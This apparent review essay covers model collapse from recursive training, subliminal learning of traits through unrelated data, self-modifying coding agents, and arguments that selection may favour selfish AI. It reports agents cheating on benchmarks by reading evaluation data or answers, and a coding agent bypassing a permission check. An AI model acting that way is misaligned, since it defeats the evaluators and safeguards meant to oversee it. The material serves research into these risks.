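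A larger dataset alone would not be enough. If the hundredth model learned from just as many examples, all from its immediate predecessor, the error would be 0.52 and would keep growing slowly. The old data therefore help both by adding examples and by being closer to the source. They have the same role as an archive of earlier agents, and keeping them is right only as long as the world they describe has not changed.

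The group then trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The table gives each model's loss (the logarithm of its perplexity) on test stories.

| Model | First generation | Fourth generation, data accumulated | Fourth generation, data replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 |
| The same, with less random sampling | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 |
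| Llama 2, 12 million parameters | 2.06 | 1.94 | 2.72 |
| Llama 2, 42 million parameters | 1.90 | 1.76 | 2.52 |
| Llama 2, 125 million parameters | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 |

With accumulated data, every model got slightly better, possibly because later generations had more data and so trained for more steps. In the second row, the model chose likely words more often than it should have, and its perplexity under replacement rose from about 6 to about 340 in four generations. The same sampling bias did no visible harm when data accumulated.

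Other kinds of model gave less clear results. In a system that generates faces, error also rose with accumulated data, though much more slowly than with replaced data, and the less common features, glasses and accessories, again disappeared first. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories, which also weakens them as a baseline.

### Mixing in fresh data

In Gerstgrasser's experiments, no real data arrived after the first generation. On the web, people keep writing, but developers often cannot tell human text from a model's. Turgeman and Tirer analyse this case for Gaussians in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026). Each new batch mixes real and generated samples, and the model learns from all batches so far without distinguishing the two kinds. The estimate converges to the truth if every batch contains a fixed share of real samples, however small, and even if that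 share shrinks towards zero slowly enough.

The speed is a different matter. As long as generated samples make up less than half of each batch, the squared error of the mean falls about as fast as it would with real data alone, apart from a constant factor. Above one half, it falls more and more slowly:

| Generated share of each new batch | Growth in total data needed to halve the squared error |
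|---|---|
| Below 50% | About 2 times |
| 75% | 4 times |
| 90% | 32 times |
| 99% | About 10^15 times |

When 99% of the data is synthetic, convergence has no practical value. In the simulation, the error at this share rises by 62% before it starts to fall. Identifying and removing the generated samples would help greatly when they are the majority. With a million samples, 90 to 95% of them synthetic, it would help about as much as a thousandfold increase in real data.

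Turgeman and Tirer also trained a diffusion model, a type of image generator, on small photographs. Quality stayed above its first-generation level as long as each batch included some real images, but never improved without them. When generated images dominated, quality eventually stopped improving, which the theory does not predict.

These results seem to contradict other recent work. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) holds that small, fixed proportions of real data are not enough. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), Dohmatob and colleagues proved that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving with more data. Some of the disagreement is about what counts as collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the word used for at least four different phenomena. They use it for error that keeps growing, so a model that merely stops improving has not collapsed in their sense.

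The errors in the Gaussian and linear models are all random, so they average out as data accumulate, but a systematic error pushes every generation in the same direction. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) isolates one such error, the truncation of the process that generates images, and finds that it alone causes a progressive drift from the real data, even with fresh data in every round. The drift can be small if most of the data are real. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), the distribution stayed stable when 90% of each generation's data were fresh.

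### Filtering by a verifier

In the cases so far, every output has had the same chance of entering the next training set. If a developer first checks the outputs and discards those that fail, selection acts on the outputs, and an output's fitness is its chance of passing the check.

Suppose 60% of a model's answers are correct, and a verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. Of 100 answers, 54 correct and 12 wrong ones pass, so 82% of the next model's training data are correct. If each model reproduces its training data faithfully, two more rounds raise this to 98%. If training instead makes a tenth of the correct answers wrong in each round, the share of correct answers settles at 85%, which follows from the same formula as in Eigen's model. Without the verifier, that share would fall by a tenth every round.

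A verifier that makes more random mistakes selects more weakly. If it accepted 60% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones, the share of correct answers would settle at 40%, lower than where it started. This is still better than having no verifier, since correct answers do not disappear.

Consistent mistakes are more dangerous because they change what selection favours. Suppose that 1% of the original answers contain an error that the verifier always passes, while correct answers pass 90% of the time. If answers are copied faithfully, the flawed ones outnumber the correct ones after 39 rounds. Meanwhile, the share of answers that pass the check rises, so a developer who looked only at this figure would see steady progress. More data of the same kind would not help, but an independent check might, if it did not miss the same errors.

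These numbers are only illustrative, but research on data selection also finds that the criterion matters. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites a result that biased selection can speed up collapse, but *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) reports that choosing training images by entropy, a measure of variety, improved diffusion models' images and helped the models generalise. A verifier that mistakes unusual answers for wrong ones will remove rare cases faster than chance would.

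Counting the rare cases may not reveal the damage. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) recursively trained an image generator, starting with pictures of clothing in which bags were a minority. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the output as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. Noise in the recycled images had blurred the real bags and caused the classifier to label some other items as bags.

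### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A filter can remove only what it can detect. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up a trait from seemingly unrelated data. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). They instructed a "teacher" model to love cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. They kept only answers made up of three-digit numbers and separators, and trained a "student" model on 10,000 of them. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named cats more often than it had before training.

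Cloud and colleagues did not find the effect when teacher and student came from different base models. If both start with the same weights, the numerical settings that determine a model's behaviour, then an adjustment that makes the student's numbers more like the teacher's tends to make the rest of its behaviour more similar too. In a model with different weights, the same numbers have no such connection with cats. A successor that starts from its predecessor's weights meets the condition of shared starting weights, but one that developers train from scratch usually does not.

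Nief and colleagues trained their students with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. The effect was strongest for additions of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the instructions at the start of the conversation. One model originally named wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training on numbers generated by a teacher with a preference for wolves, it did so in 50.4% of answers with the same opening instructions as in training, but only 12.9% without them.

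They therefore consider subliminal learning an unstable channel for passing on traits. The criticism may not apply to the OpenAI models in which Cloud and colleagues reliably found the effect, since OpenAI has not published how it fine-tunes them. Checking the numbers one by one does not prevent the effect, because lists from a teacher model that prefers cats pass as easily as any other model's. Other researchers eliminated it by excluding from training the numbers on which teacher and student would have made different predictions, but this requires access to both models.

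### How closely the experiments resemble real training

Shumailov's and Gerstgrasser's language models had at most 125 million parameters and went through at most ten generations. Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned an existing model because they considered repeated training from scratch too expensive. Developers also don't normally delete all earlier data in every generation. Gerstgrasser and colleagues point out that Meta's training sets grew from 1.4 trillion tokens for Llama 1 to 15 trillion for Llama 3, presumably accumulating both human and generated text. Such growth does not by itself remove the protection that old data give. In Turgeman and Tirer's model, the squared error of the mean never exceeds twice its initial value, however large the later batches are and even if they contain no real data.

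The web also mixes the output of many models. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) notes that few researchers have studied the long-term effects of this mixing. The bell curves suggest that it could help, because the variety lost within each lineage reappears as differences between lineages, so pooling the output of many separate lineages would restore the original spread. But models that already share most of their training data have not drifted independently, so mixing their output would restore much less.

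Laboratory experiments usually feed a model's output straight back into training. *Technohybridism* (2026) points out that outside the laboratory, people and institutions first select which machine-written text persists, and that text becomes future training data. Editors who correct a false claim before publishing it act as verifiers, while readers who share a false claim because it is entertaining give it more chances to enter the next model's training data.

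## Experiments with AI agents that rewrite their own code

In most experiments with agents that rewrite their own code, the language model stays fixed and the agents change only their harness. Researchers save every version and its test results, so they can check which changes helped and which agents left successors.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues started with a simple agent that used the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or replacing whole files. They tested its descendants on two collections of programming tasks. In SWE-bench Verified, an agent has to fix reported problems in existing Python projects. In Polyglot, it mostly writes new code in one of several languages. To solve the Polyglot tasks, the agents used o3-mini instead of Claude.

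In each of the 80 rounds, the system picks a parent from the archive. An agent's chance of being picked is proportional to 1/(1 + e^(−10(s − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + c), where s is the share of its tasks it solves and c is its number of working children. Between two agents with no working children, one that solves half its tasks is about ten times as likely to be picked as one that solves a fifth. If the better agent has nine working children and the other still has none, the two are about equally likely to be picked, so the system does not pick the highest-scoring agent every round.

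A reasoning model, OpenAI's o1, then reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes a general improvement, which the parent writes into a copy of its own code. On SWE-bench, the system sometimes replaces the failed task with a goal its designers wrote, such as avoiding empty answers. If the new agent does well enough on its first ten tasks, it attempts about 50 more, and the best agents attempt 200 SWE-bench tasks in all.

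Over 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best score on SWE-bench rose from 20% to 50%. On the full Polyglot collection, the best agent solved 30.7% of the tasks, compared with 14.2% for the first agent. The later agents could edit individual lines instead of whole files, attempted a task several times, and had a language model choose the best attempt.

The highest of many noisy scores is usually an overestimate, so part of such a gain is luck. But the improvements also helped with other language models and on tasks not used for selection. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19.0% of 200 SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of Polyglot tasks, twice as many as the first agent.

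To find out what caused the gains, Zhang and colleagues removed one part of the system at a time. In one version, the first agent wrote every change, so its descendants could get better at coding without getting better at editing agents. Another version had no archive and always edited the latest agent that still worked. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (Rong He, 2026), which analysed the public logs, reports best SWE-bench scores of 39% with the fixed editor and 23% without an archive. Without an archive, a bad change stays in the lineage and makes further progress harder. In the full system, two ancestors of the final agent scored lower than their parents but could still have successors because the archive kept them.

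Zhang and colleagues conclude that self-improvement and the archive are both essential. But the logs contain only one run of each version on each benchmark, so chance may explain some of the difference.

### Choosing parents by their descendants

An agent that scores well can still produce weak descendants. In Harris's model, this is the difference between a program's fitness and its lineage exponent. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025) took each agent in a finished run and compared the best score among its descendants with the figure the search had used to choose parents. For the Darwin Gödel Machine on 60 SWE-bench tasks, the correlation was only 0.285, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation.

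The Huxley-Gödel Machine instead scores an agent by pooling its test results with those of all its descendants and taking the overall pass rate. Suppose agent A passed 6 of 10 tests and its descendants passed 12 of 40, while agent B passed 4 of 10 and its descendants passed 22 of 40. The pooled scores are 36% for A and 52% for B, so it ranks B higher even though A itself passed more tests.

| Figure used to choose parents | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
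|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Improving Coding Agent, a similar earlier system | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.285 | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.357 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 0.778 | 0.512 | 0.626 | 0.873 |

The weighted correlations give more influence to agents whose estimates rest on more tests. Without the weights, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's lead on SWE-bench is much smaller. Wang and colleagues left each agent's own score and the branch with its best descendant out of the pooled estimate, to avoid predicting a result from itself. They apparently computed each method's correlation on the agents that method had produced, so the comparison used a different set of agents for each of the three methods.

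The Huxley-Gödel Machine also separates making agents from testing them. The Darwin Gödel Machine tests each new agent on a fixed batch of tasks right away, even if the agent fails the early ones. The Huxley-Gödel Machine assigns one task at a time. To choose an agent, it draws a random value for each one from the range that its results so far make plausible, then picks the agent with the highest value. Agents with few results have a wide range, so they are still picked sometimes. The system creates a new agent only when the number of tests, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents, which allows about 55 agents after 800 tests.

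Each method started from the same first agent and could use up to 800 tests. On SWE-bench, the Self-Improving Coding Agent ran into repeated errors after 360 tests and could make no further changes. The final scores were:

| | First agent | Self-Improving Coding Agent | Darwin Gödel Machine | Huxley-Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench (60 tasks) | 40% | 50.0% | 53.3% | 56.7% |
| Polyglot | 20.3% | 25.4% | 27.1% | 30.5% |

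On SWE-bench, the system beats the Darwin Gödel Machine by two tasks. Its advantage in computing time is clearer. It used 517 processor-hours instead of 1,231 on SWE-bench, and 347 instead of 2,385 on Polyglot. Some of that saving comes from running edits and tests in parallel, which is unrelated to how the system selects parents.

In a larger run with 8,000 tests on all 500 SWE-bench tasks, the score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. On 207 tasks from a related benchmark that the search had never used, the evolved agent solved 40.1% and its ancestor 34.8%.

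Wang and colleagues also prove that a system given the best score each lineage would reach could make the same decisions as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent matters, that tests are repeatable and that proofs use no resources. The actual system can only estimate that best score from the descendants an agent already has. A new agent has none, so the system has to use the agent's own score at first.

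### Whether failures direct the changes

A rising best score does not show how the system found its improvements. The agents may have understood their failures and repaired them, made changes that were useful regardless of the failure, or tried many changes, with selection keeping the ones that happened to work.

He modelled a test of the first explanation on Luria and Delbrück's fluctuation test. The Darwin Gödel Machine bases each change on either a goal written by its designers or a *target*, a task drawn at random from those the parent failed. If the choice of target makes no difference, the child should solve the target no more often than the other tasks its parent failed. For example, if a parent failed 40 tasks and its child solves four of them, the target would have a 10% chance of being among the four. Adding up these chances over all such changes gives the number of targets the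 children should solve if the choice of target makes no difference.

This comparison is possible for 145 changes in the logs. The new agents repaired 12 of the 145 targets (8.3%), while 16.4 would be expected by chance. They repaired 11.6% of the parents' other failures. The difference of −3.3 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from −8.2 to +2.0, so the data are compatible with no effect or a small positive one. In the main SWE-bench run, the new agents repaired none of 23 targets.

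He also expressed the result as a bet. A gambler starts with one unit and repeatedly stakes part of what they have on the target, at odds that are fair if the target makes no difference. Reaching 20 units would be evidence of directed repair at the usual 5% level, but the gambler would have ended with 0.15. If reading about a failure had raised its chance of repair by eight percentage points, a simpler version of the test would have detected this 89% of the time.

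The changes were not directed at broader groups of failures either. When the target was a task in Rust, for instance, the new agent was not detectably better at the parent's other failures in Rust than at those in other languages. This may be because the instructions asked for general improvements, and the agent that implemented a proposal never saw the failure. Early in the SWE-bench run, three different failures in two projects led to the same proposal, to let agents edit a range of lines. Changes that began with goals written by people did no better than those that began with a failed task. They changed the score by 0.34 points on average, compared with 0.33.

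Of the 58 tasks, a typical change in the main run repaired about seven and broke about six. Scores rose by an average of 1.1 points per change, but with only 39 changes and a standard deviation of 7.2 points, this is indistinguishable from zero. However, differences between agents were mostly heritable. An agent that scored ten points higher than another had successors that scored about 6.5 points higher.

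The transmission term of the Price equation was close to zero among working agents, and selection had heritable variation to act on. He simulated whether this would be enough. In the simulation, changes help and harm equally on average. The spread of their effects, the share of attempts that produce a working agent, and the noise in testing all match the logs. The simulation chooses parents by the Darwin Gödel Machine's own rules. Each row of the table summarises 2,000 simulated SWE-bench runs.

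| Version | Average change in score, in points | Best score in the logs | Best score in simulations: median | Range of the middle 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | +1.1 | 50% | 51% | 37–65% |
| Fixed editor | −0.7 | 39% | 44% | 31–59% |
| No archive | +0.1 | 23% | 24% | 23–27% |

Selection among changes that bring no benefit on average could therefore have produced all three results. The simulated range for the fixed editor includes the full system's 50%, so the gap between the two could be luck. Luck is a much harder way to explain the gap between either of them and the version without an archive. In that version, each working agent replaced its parent whatever its score, so there was no selection for better agents.

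Self-editing did have one advantage over a fixed editor. It produced a working agent in 49% of attempts on SWE-bench and 75% on Polyglot, compared with 33% and 23% for the fixed editor. Between the first and second halves of the SWE-bench run, the rate for self-editing rose from 43% to 55%, while the rate for the fixed editor fell from 42% to 23%. The fixed editor was the first agent, and it became less reliable as its descendants changed, while agents that edited themselves kept up with their own code. He found no sign that better agents made more valuable changes. He compares the rise in working agents to the evolution of robustness in organisms. The rise is limited, because a system that starts with 43% working agents can increase that share at most about 2.3-fold before it reaches 100%.

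Reading failures may still have been useful. A tool for editing single lines, for example, may help with every task, and so repair the targeted failure no more often than others. The changes were also not necessarily blind in every sense. Nearly all random programs crash, and most mutations that affect an organism's fitness lower it. An editor does much better than random change if it produces a working agent half the time and its working changes help about as much as they harm. If about half the working changes are improvements, about a quarter of all attempts are improvements. By the earlier rough estimate, frequent modification can be worthwhile at that rate even in a small archive.

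The simulation shows only that selection could have been enough. It is not an independent prediction, because its settings came from the runs it was meant to explain. The data from the run without an archive would also fit an average benefit of up to about half a point per change, which would add up to about five points over ten generations. The logs cover only one system, with language models from 2024, and each agent took its tests once. The paper is a recent preprint by a single author, but he has published the data and the code that recomputes its figures.

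### Controlled tests of feedback

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a failure influences the code only through a proposal meant to be general. Two further studies therefore tested a direct connection between a failure and the resulting rewrite. In the first, a small language model, Qwen3-4B, answered 180 reasoning questions using a short set of instructions. The model then received one question it had failed, together with the correct answer, and rewrote the instructions.

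Here the failure did direct the change. With the new instructions, the model answered the target question correctly in 14 of 27 cases, compared with 7.6 expected by chance. But its overall score fell by 19 percentage points on average. Of the 180 questions, it had originally failed 37 and answered 143 correctly. It now solved about 10 (28%) of the 37 but failed about 44 (31%) of the 143, a net loss of 34 questions.

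As an agent gets better, fixing more tasks than it breaks gets harder. An agent that solves 80% of its tasks has four times as many successes as failures, so to keep the same score, it must fix failures at four times the rate at which it breaks successes.

More than half of the broken answers had the wrong form, such as a missing answer line, often because the model had rewritten the instruction about length and format. More lenient scoring roughly halved the average loss.

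The results improved when He planted faulty rules in the instructions, two of which caused many failures. Revisions then repaired 61% of the targets and 24% of other failures, and raised the overall score by 5.4 points. One rule told the model to round arithmetic results to the nearest ten. In five of six cases, the model recognised that rounding caused the error and restricted the rule. Another rule told it to write counts in words, so it answered "five" where the correct answer was "5". In six of the 12 cases, the model said it had *not* followed the rule. None of the 12 revisions corrected the problem, and two made the rule stricter. (The paper contradicts itself about whether He or an AI assistant classified these explanations.) An agent can thus correctly identify which answer failed and still pass on the cause of the failure to its successor.

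For the second study, He wrote the analysis plan before collecting data and tested every revision on questions not used to produce it. He also kept the target failure the same and varied the feedback. Qwen3-4B repaired the target failure 20 percentage points more often when the feedback showed that failure than when it showed another from the same category. For a second model, Phi-4-mini, the difference was 7 points and could have been due to chance.

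Revisions that better repaired their target often did not improve accuracy on new questions. With the original instructions, Qwen's revisions lowered its accuracy on 240 new questions by 0.2 to 1.0 points. With a planted rounding rule, they raised it by 2.2 to 4.4 points. A further experiment ran the process for eight steps and kept a revision only if it did not lower the score on a separate set of questions. Accuracy rose by 14.5 points when there was a planted rule to remove and by 0.4 points when there was none. GEPA, an established method for improving instructions, did about equally well.

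The last experiment used an agent that answers questions about a shop's orders by writing short programs. These programs call a shared set of helper functions, and He planted bugs in three of the functions. An agent that saw a failure from the same family of questions repaired the target failure as often as one that saw the target itself. Failures from other families helped much less. The test that He ran on the Darwin Gödel Machine could miss such an effect, because fixing a shared cause also repairs the failures that the test compares with the target.

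Knowing where to make the change also helped the agent. When He restricted changes to the part of the code responsible for the errors, the agent gained 11.2 points on new questions, compared with 4.4 points when it could rewrite everything. The agent without planted bugs also gained, because some of its own errors had a common cause, such as comparing dollars with cents. He suggests that improvement may depend more on whether failures share a cause that the agent can change than on the editing method, but says his studies do not establish this.

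Melcer and colleagues found that automatic prompt improvement works about as well with deliberately wrong feedback as with correct feedback. Selection can therefore produce progress even when the feedback carries no useful information, but it has to discard more changes.

### Learning from the rest of the population

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent learns only from its own record, although the archive holds records from dozens of other agents that attempted the same tasks. A later system, Group-Evolving Agents, selects a few parents at a time and lets them share their task records and past changes. *The View from Nowhere* (Yan, Hou and colleagues, 2026) cites this system's reported scores of 71.0% on SWE-bench and 88.3% on Polyglot. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 56.7% and 68.3% with the same language models.

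Yan and colleagues extend the sharing to the whole population. Before a parent agent changes itself, a language model compares how all earlier agents handled one task that the parent attempted. The model's output lists how often each outcome occurred, what seems to distinguish successes from failures, and which files to look at. The parent then checks this explanation against its own code.

One SWE-bench task had 17 records. Six agents had solved the task, ten had submitted nothing, and one had changed only the tests. Earlier agents had tried to fix the empty submissions by allowing more attempts. This had not worked reliably, which an agent with only its own record could not have known. Comparing the records showed that an agent could finish without checking whether it had produced anything. The new agent made this check and tried to repair an empty result.

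With the same language models and the same first agent, ten generations of two new agents each gave the following results:

| | First agent | Group-Evolving Agents | Population-wide comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, 200 tasks | 52.0% | 68.9% | 72.1% |
| Polyglot, 225 tasks | 65.1% | 90.8% | 96.7% |
| Tokens used on SWE-bench | – | 2.98 billion | 1.92 billion |
| Tokens used on Polyglot | – | 0.99 billion | 0.41 billion |

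The first agent already scored slightly higher on SWE-bench than the Darwin Gödel Machine's final agent, presumably because of its newer language model. A better model can therefore raise the score as much as 80 rounds of self-modification. Most of the tasks in the table were not used during evolution, and the population-wide method also led on those alone. Each method was run only twice on SWE-bench and three times on Polyglot, but on both benchmarks the worst run of the population-wide method found a better agent than the best run of the other method.

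More records alone did not explain the gain. In one variant on Polyglot, the parent received a separate summary of every agent's record, but no comparison between them. The best agents from this and other variants without a comparison solved 90.0% to 93.3% of the 60 tasks used for evolution, while those from variants with a comparison solved 98.3% to 100%. This fits the models of copying, in which agents gain from others' experience only if they can tell which of it is useful.

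Yan and colleagues motivate their method with the gap between what a population of agents solves together and what its best agent solves alone. With Group-Evolving Agents on Polyglot, the agents together solved all 60 tasks, but the best one solved only about 86% of them. The new method reduced this gap from 14.4 points to 0.6. But luck can produce such a gap even if all agents are equally able. If each of 20 agents has a 10% chance of solving a task, there is an 88% chance that at least one will solve it. When Yan and colleagues ran the best agent from Group-Evolving Agents five times, it solved every task at least once and 85% of them every time. So on Polyglot, it mostly lacked reliability, not abilities that other agents had. The new method improved reliability, but only from an average of 92% to 96% in these repeated tests.

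### Forecasting the effect of a change

An agent can also use inherited records to predict what a change will do. *Predict Before You Modify* (Xie, Xu and Jiang, 2026) added a forecaster to HyperAgents, an extension of the Darwin Gödel Machine whose agents can also rewrite the code that proposes changes. The forecaster reads a proposed change and earlier results, and predicts the outcome of each task. If the predicted score is lower than the parent's actual score, the agent sees the forecast and may revise its proposal once. The system tests the new agent either way, so the forecast affects which variants arise but does not decide which survive.

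The forecaster evolves as well. Every five generations, an agent compares past forecasts with what happened and rewrites the forecaster. The new version replaces the old one only if it better predicts the next five changes, which it has not seen.

Xie and colleagues measured progress by the best score so far, averaged over 40 generations, so finding good agents early raises the result. On Polyglot, the median over five runs was 0.306 with the forecaster and 0.210 without it, a lead of 46%. But forecasting and revising also use computing power, and when both systems had the same number of tokens, the lead shrank to 10.9%. The first agent solved 16.3% of 166 tasks not used during evolution. The best agents improved on this by 13.25 percentage points with the forecaster and 5.42 points without it.

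Agents that revised every proposal with a forecast also progressed faster than agents that revised every proposal without one. Agents that revised only the proposals with poor forecasts did better still, with a median of 27 revisions per run instead of 40. So the forecasts directed variation to some extent, in a system whose designers gave it access to much the same records as before.

Forecasts improved modestly with experience. Rewritten forecasters made better predictions than their predecessors in 19 of 28 comparisons. When tested on the same past changes, the final forecasters had between 8.7% and 24.4% less error than the first ones. Some of what they learned also applied to a new task. Agents learning to grade mathematics started with a forecaster that had evolved on reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots. They graded four more of 100 new solutions correctly than agents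 that started with a fresh forecaster.

### What the benchmark selects for

In all these systems, agents leave successors because they do well on a benchmark that people chose. Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2026) nevertheless write in *DarwinX* that they mean "natural selection" literally, because no one picks the winners by hand. Their system, from the software company Salesforce, evolves the harness of the company's own agent, Monet. In Godfrey-Smith's view, it matters little whether such a process is called natural selection. The contents of the benchmark matter much more.

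The Darwin Gödel Machine adds every working agent to its archive, even one that solves fewer tasks than its parent. DarwinX keeps such agents for reference, but normally builds on a new agent only if it gains more tasks than it loses compared with its parent, and the losses stay within a fixed limit. A change that gains seven tasks and loses six would meet the first condition but probably not the second. Because one lucky attempt can look like an improvement, DarwinX tests promising agents again before relying on them. It can also merge changes from several lineages, which Harris's model does not allow.

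On the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, Monet's score rose from 75.5% to 83.2%. DarwinX had used the same tasks for selection, so the gain is weak evidence of better performance on new tasks. TerminalWorld, a similar benchmark, had separate tasks for the final test. The score on its selection tasks rose from 50.5% to 100%. On the 41 unseen tasks, the merged agent solved 28, its ancestor 25, and four specialised agents between 24 and 27, so the merged agent was only slightly better than the best of its relatives.

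The largest gain came in a test of web browsing. DarwinX evolved Monet on 300 artificial tasks scored by a language model, then tested it on 1,260 others scored by an automatic check. Monet's score rose from 43.5% to 93.0%. DarwinX rejected every merged agent in this run, so all the progress came through single lineages.

Selecting agents by score can reward cheating, as in Gong and colleagues' example of a coding agent that bypasses a permission check. In the browsing test, cheating became rarer. The Salesforce team examined nearly all the attempts and found that 293 of the original agent's attempts broke the rules, for example by reading data meant for the evaluation, compared with 17 of the evolved agent's. The team counted these attempts as failures. It notes that safeguards in the software may also have contributed to the decline. In Terminal-Bench, an audit of 370 successful attempts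 confirmed one shortcut, in which an agent read the answer in a published description of the task.

A benchmark can also leave out something people care about. Zhang and colleagues warn that if the benchmark does not measure safety, self-modification could make an agent's faults worse over successive generations, although they found no harmful behaviour in their own agents. When they ran the Darwin Gödel Machine only on Polyglot's Python tasks, the resulting agent was slightly better at Python and worse at other languages than one evolved on tasks in all the languages.

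## Whether selection will shape agents that can plan their descendants

Every agent in the previous section depended on a benchmark and a computing budget that people had provided. An agent that could pay for its own computers and build its own successors would not need people to provide either. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers have argued for more than twenty years about whether natural selection would determine what such agents are like or whether the agents could use their foresight to choose their own traits, and the answer is still unclear.

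### The case for selection

Nick Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) is an early argument that competition could eliminate much of what people value. It imagines a society of *uploads*, people who run as software after a scan of their brains. Uploads can copy themselves almost instantly and hire specialised software for any mental task, including decisions about their personal lives. Some prefer to think for themselves, but those who hand over more of their minds are more productive, so they earn more and make more copies. The process may end in a rich and technologically advanced society in which nobody is conscious. In a second scenario, the workers stay conscious, but endless dull work maximises fitness, and humour, love and games disappear.

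Bostrom doubts that play and art would survive as ways of showing off, like a peacock's tail, which is useless except as proof of health. He argues that an auditor who can inspect a mind directly would supply the same proof more efficiently. He does not predict either scenario, but thinks nobody has good grounds for ruling them out.

Less efficient agents need not die out. Suppose conscious uploads own 99% of all wealth and increase their wealth by 1% a year, while their more efficient rivals increase theirs by 3%. The two groups are equally rich after about 234 years. After twice that time, the conscious uploads own only 1% of all wealth, but they are about a hundred times as wealthy as they were at the start. Bostrom would still call this a disaster, because the rivals use up resources that could have supported more worthwhile lives.

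The economist Robin Hanson applied similar reasoning to space in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), which describes colonists who have been spreading out from Earth for hundreds of thousands of years. Each colony builds up industry at a star or similar site and then launches seeds towards new ones, and the first seeds to arrive get the best sites. If one group's frontier advances at 50% of the speed of light and another's at 49%, the faster group is 5,000 light years ahead after 500,000 years. Only colonists whose strategies are close to the fastest possible remain at the frontier, and they spend almost nothing on luxuries.

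The prediction is much weaker behind the frontier. The first colonists at a site can defend it against later arrivals, and colonists who leave a few people behind to live as they please lose little in the race. Selection may therefore have little effect on ways of life in most settled regions. Hanson also says the analysis requires personalities that stay stable across generations, enough generations, and enough variety among the colonists. He gave his combined assumptions at least a 5% chance of applying well to at least 5% of humanity's descendants a million years from now.

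In *On Evolved Values* (2021), Hanson predicts that with enough further evolution, our descendants will know that they value having descendants and will work out how to get them. Humans today have instead inherited a jumble of desires that used to lead to children. As Bostrom points out, a man who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate to sperm banks whenever he could, but few men do. A direct aim still gives good guidance when the environment changes, while a jumble of desires may not. Hanson thinks his prediction holds for both biological and artificial descendants, and under any government. If a government decided who may reproduce, selection would favour those who were best at winning its approval.

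### Values and behaviour

Selection acts on what agents do, whatever their reasons. An agent that cares only about mathematics may plan to use the next thousand generations to make copies of itself and then have all of them prove theorems. During those generations, it leaves as many successors as an agent that values successors for their own sake, so selection favours neither. The mathematical lineage falls behind only when it diverts resources from copying. If it devotes 1% of its resources to theorems each generation, its size relative to its rival's falls to 37% after 100 generations and to less than 1% after 500.

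The argument therefore predicts thrift more reliably than it predicts values, and it is strongest if competition never ends. If all resources eventually have secure owners, a patient lineage can stop competing and use its share as it likes. Until then, it has to preserve its goal through every redesign. An ideal agent would do this, but a slightly imperfect one might not.

Hanson has since partly changed his mind. In *More On Evolved Values*, he compares the conscious mind to a press secretary, whose job is to make a good impression and attract allies. Evolved agents might therefore profess a variety of values, some close to present human ones, even if their decisions served reproduction.

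Foresight can also change behaviour before anyone has gone bankrupt or died. Bostrom notes that a group that expects to lose out to harder-working rivals may give up its leisure in advance. But agents that plan can also make deals, which bacteria cannot. If they can commit permanently to an alliance, some less competitive agents may join the winning side early in exchange for lasting protection. In *Coming Commitment Conflicts*, Hanson likewise expects coalitions whose members promote one another's descendants, though he warns that agents could bind themselves too tightly and be stuck with partners who no longer suit them.

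### Competition among AI systems

Neither uploads nor interstellar colonists exist yet. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, applied the argument to the AI industry in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). The paper's two premises are that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour and that it may become a dominant force in AI development. Here, "selfish" agents are those that spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to.

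Hendrycks argues that AI systems easily meet Lewontin's three conditions. They will vary, because companies, armies and private users want different things from them. They will resemble their predecessors, because developers customise existing agents and agents imitate one another. Even when developers train a model from scratch, they reuse earlier designs and data. Fast development preserves this resemblance, since it only means that many similar generations follow one another quickly. Finally, some AI systems will spread more than others.

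Knowing that agents meet the conditions for natural selection does little to predict which traits will spread. In Hendrycks's example of evolution outside biology, Chrome spread while Internet Explorer declined because users found Chrome faster and more reliable. Selection favored what users wanted in that case, but among AI agents it could favor something worse if users cannot tell a useful agent from one that only appears useful, a possibility Hendrycks stresses.

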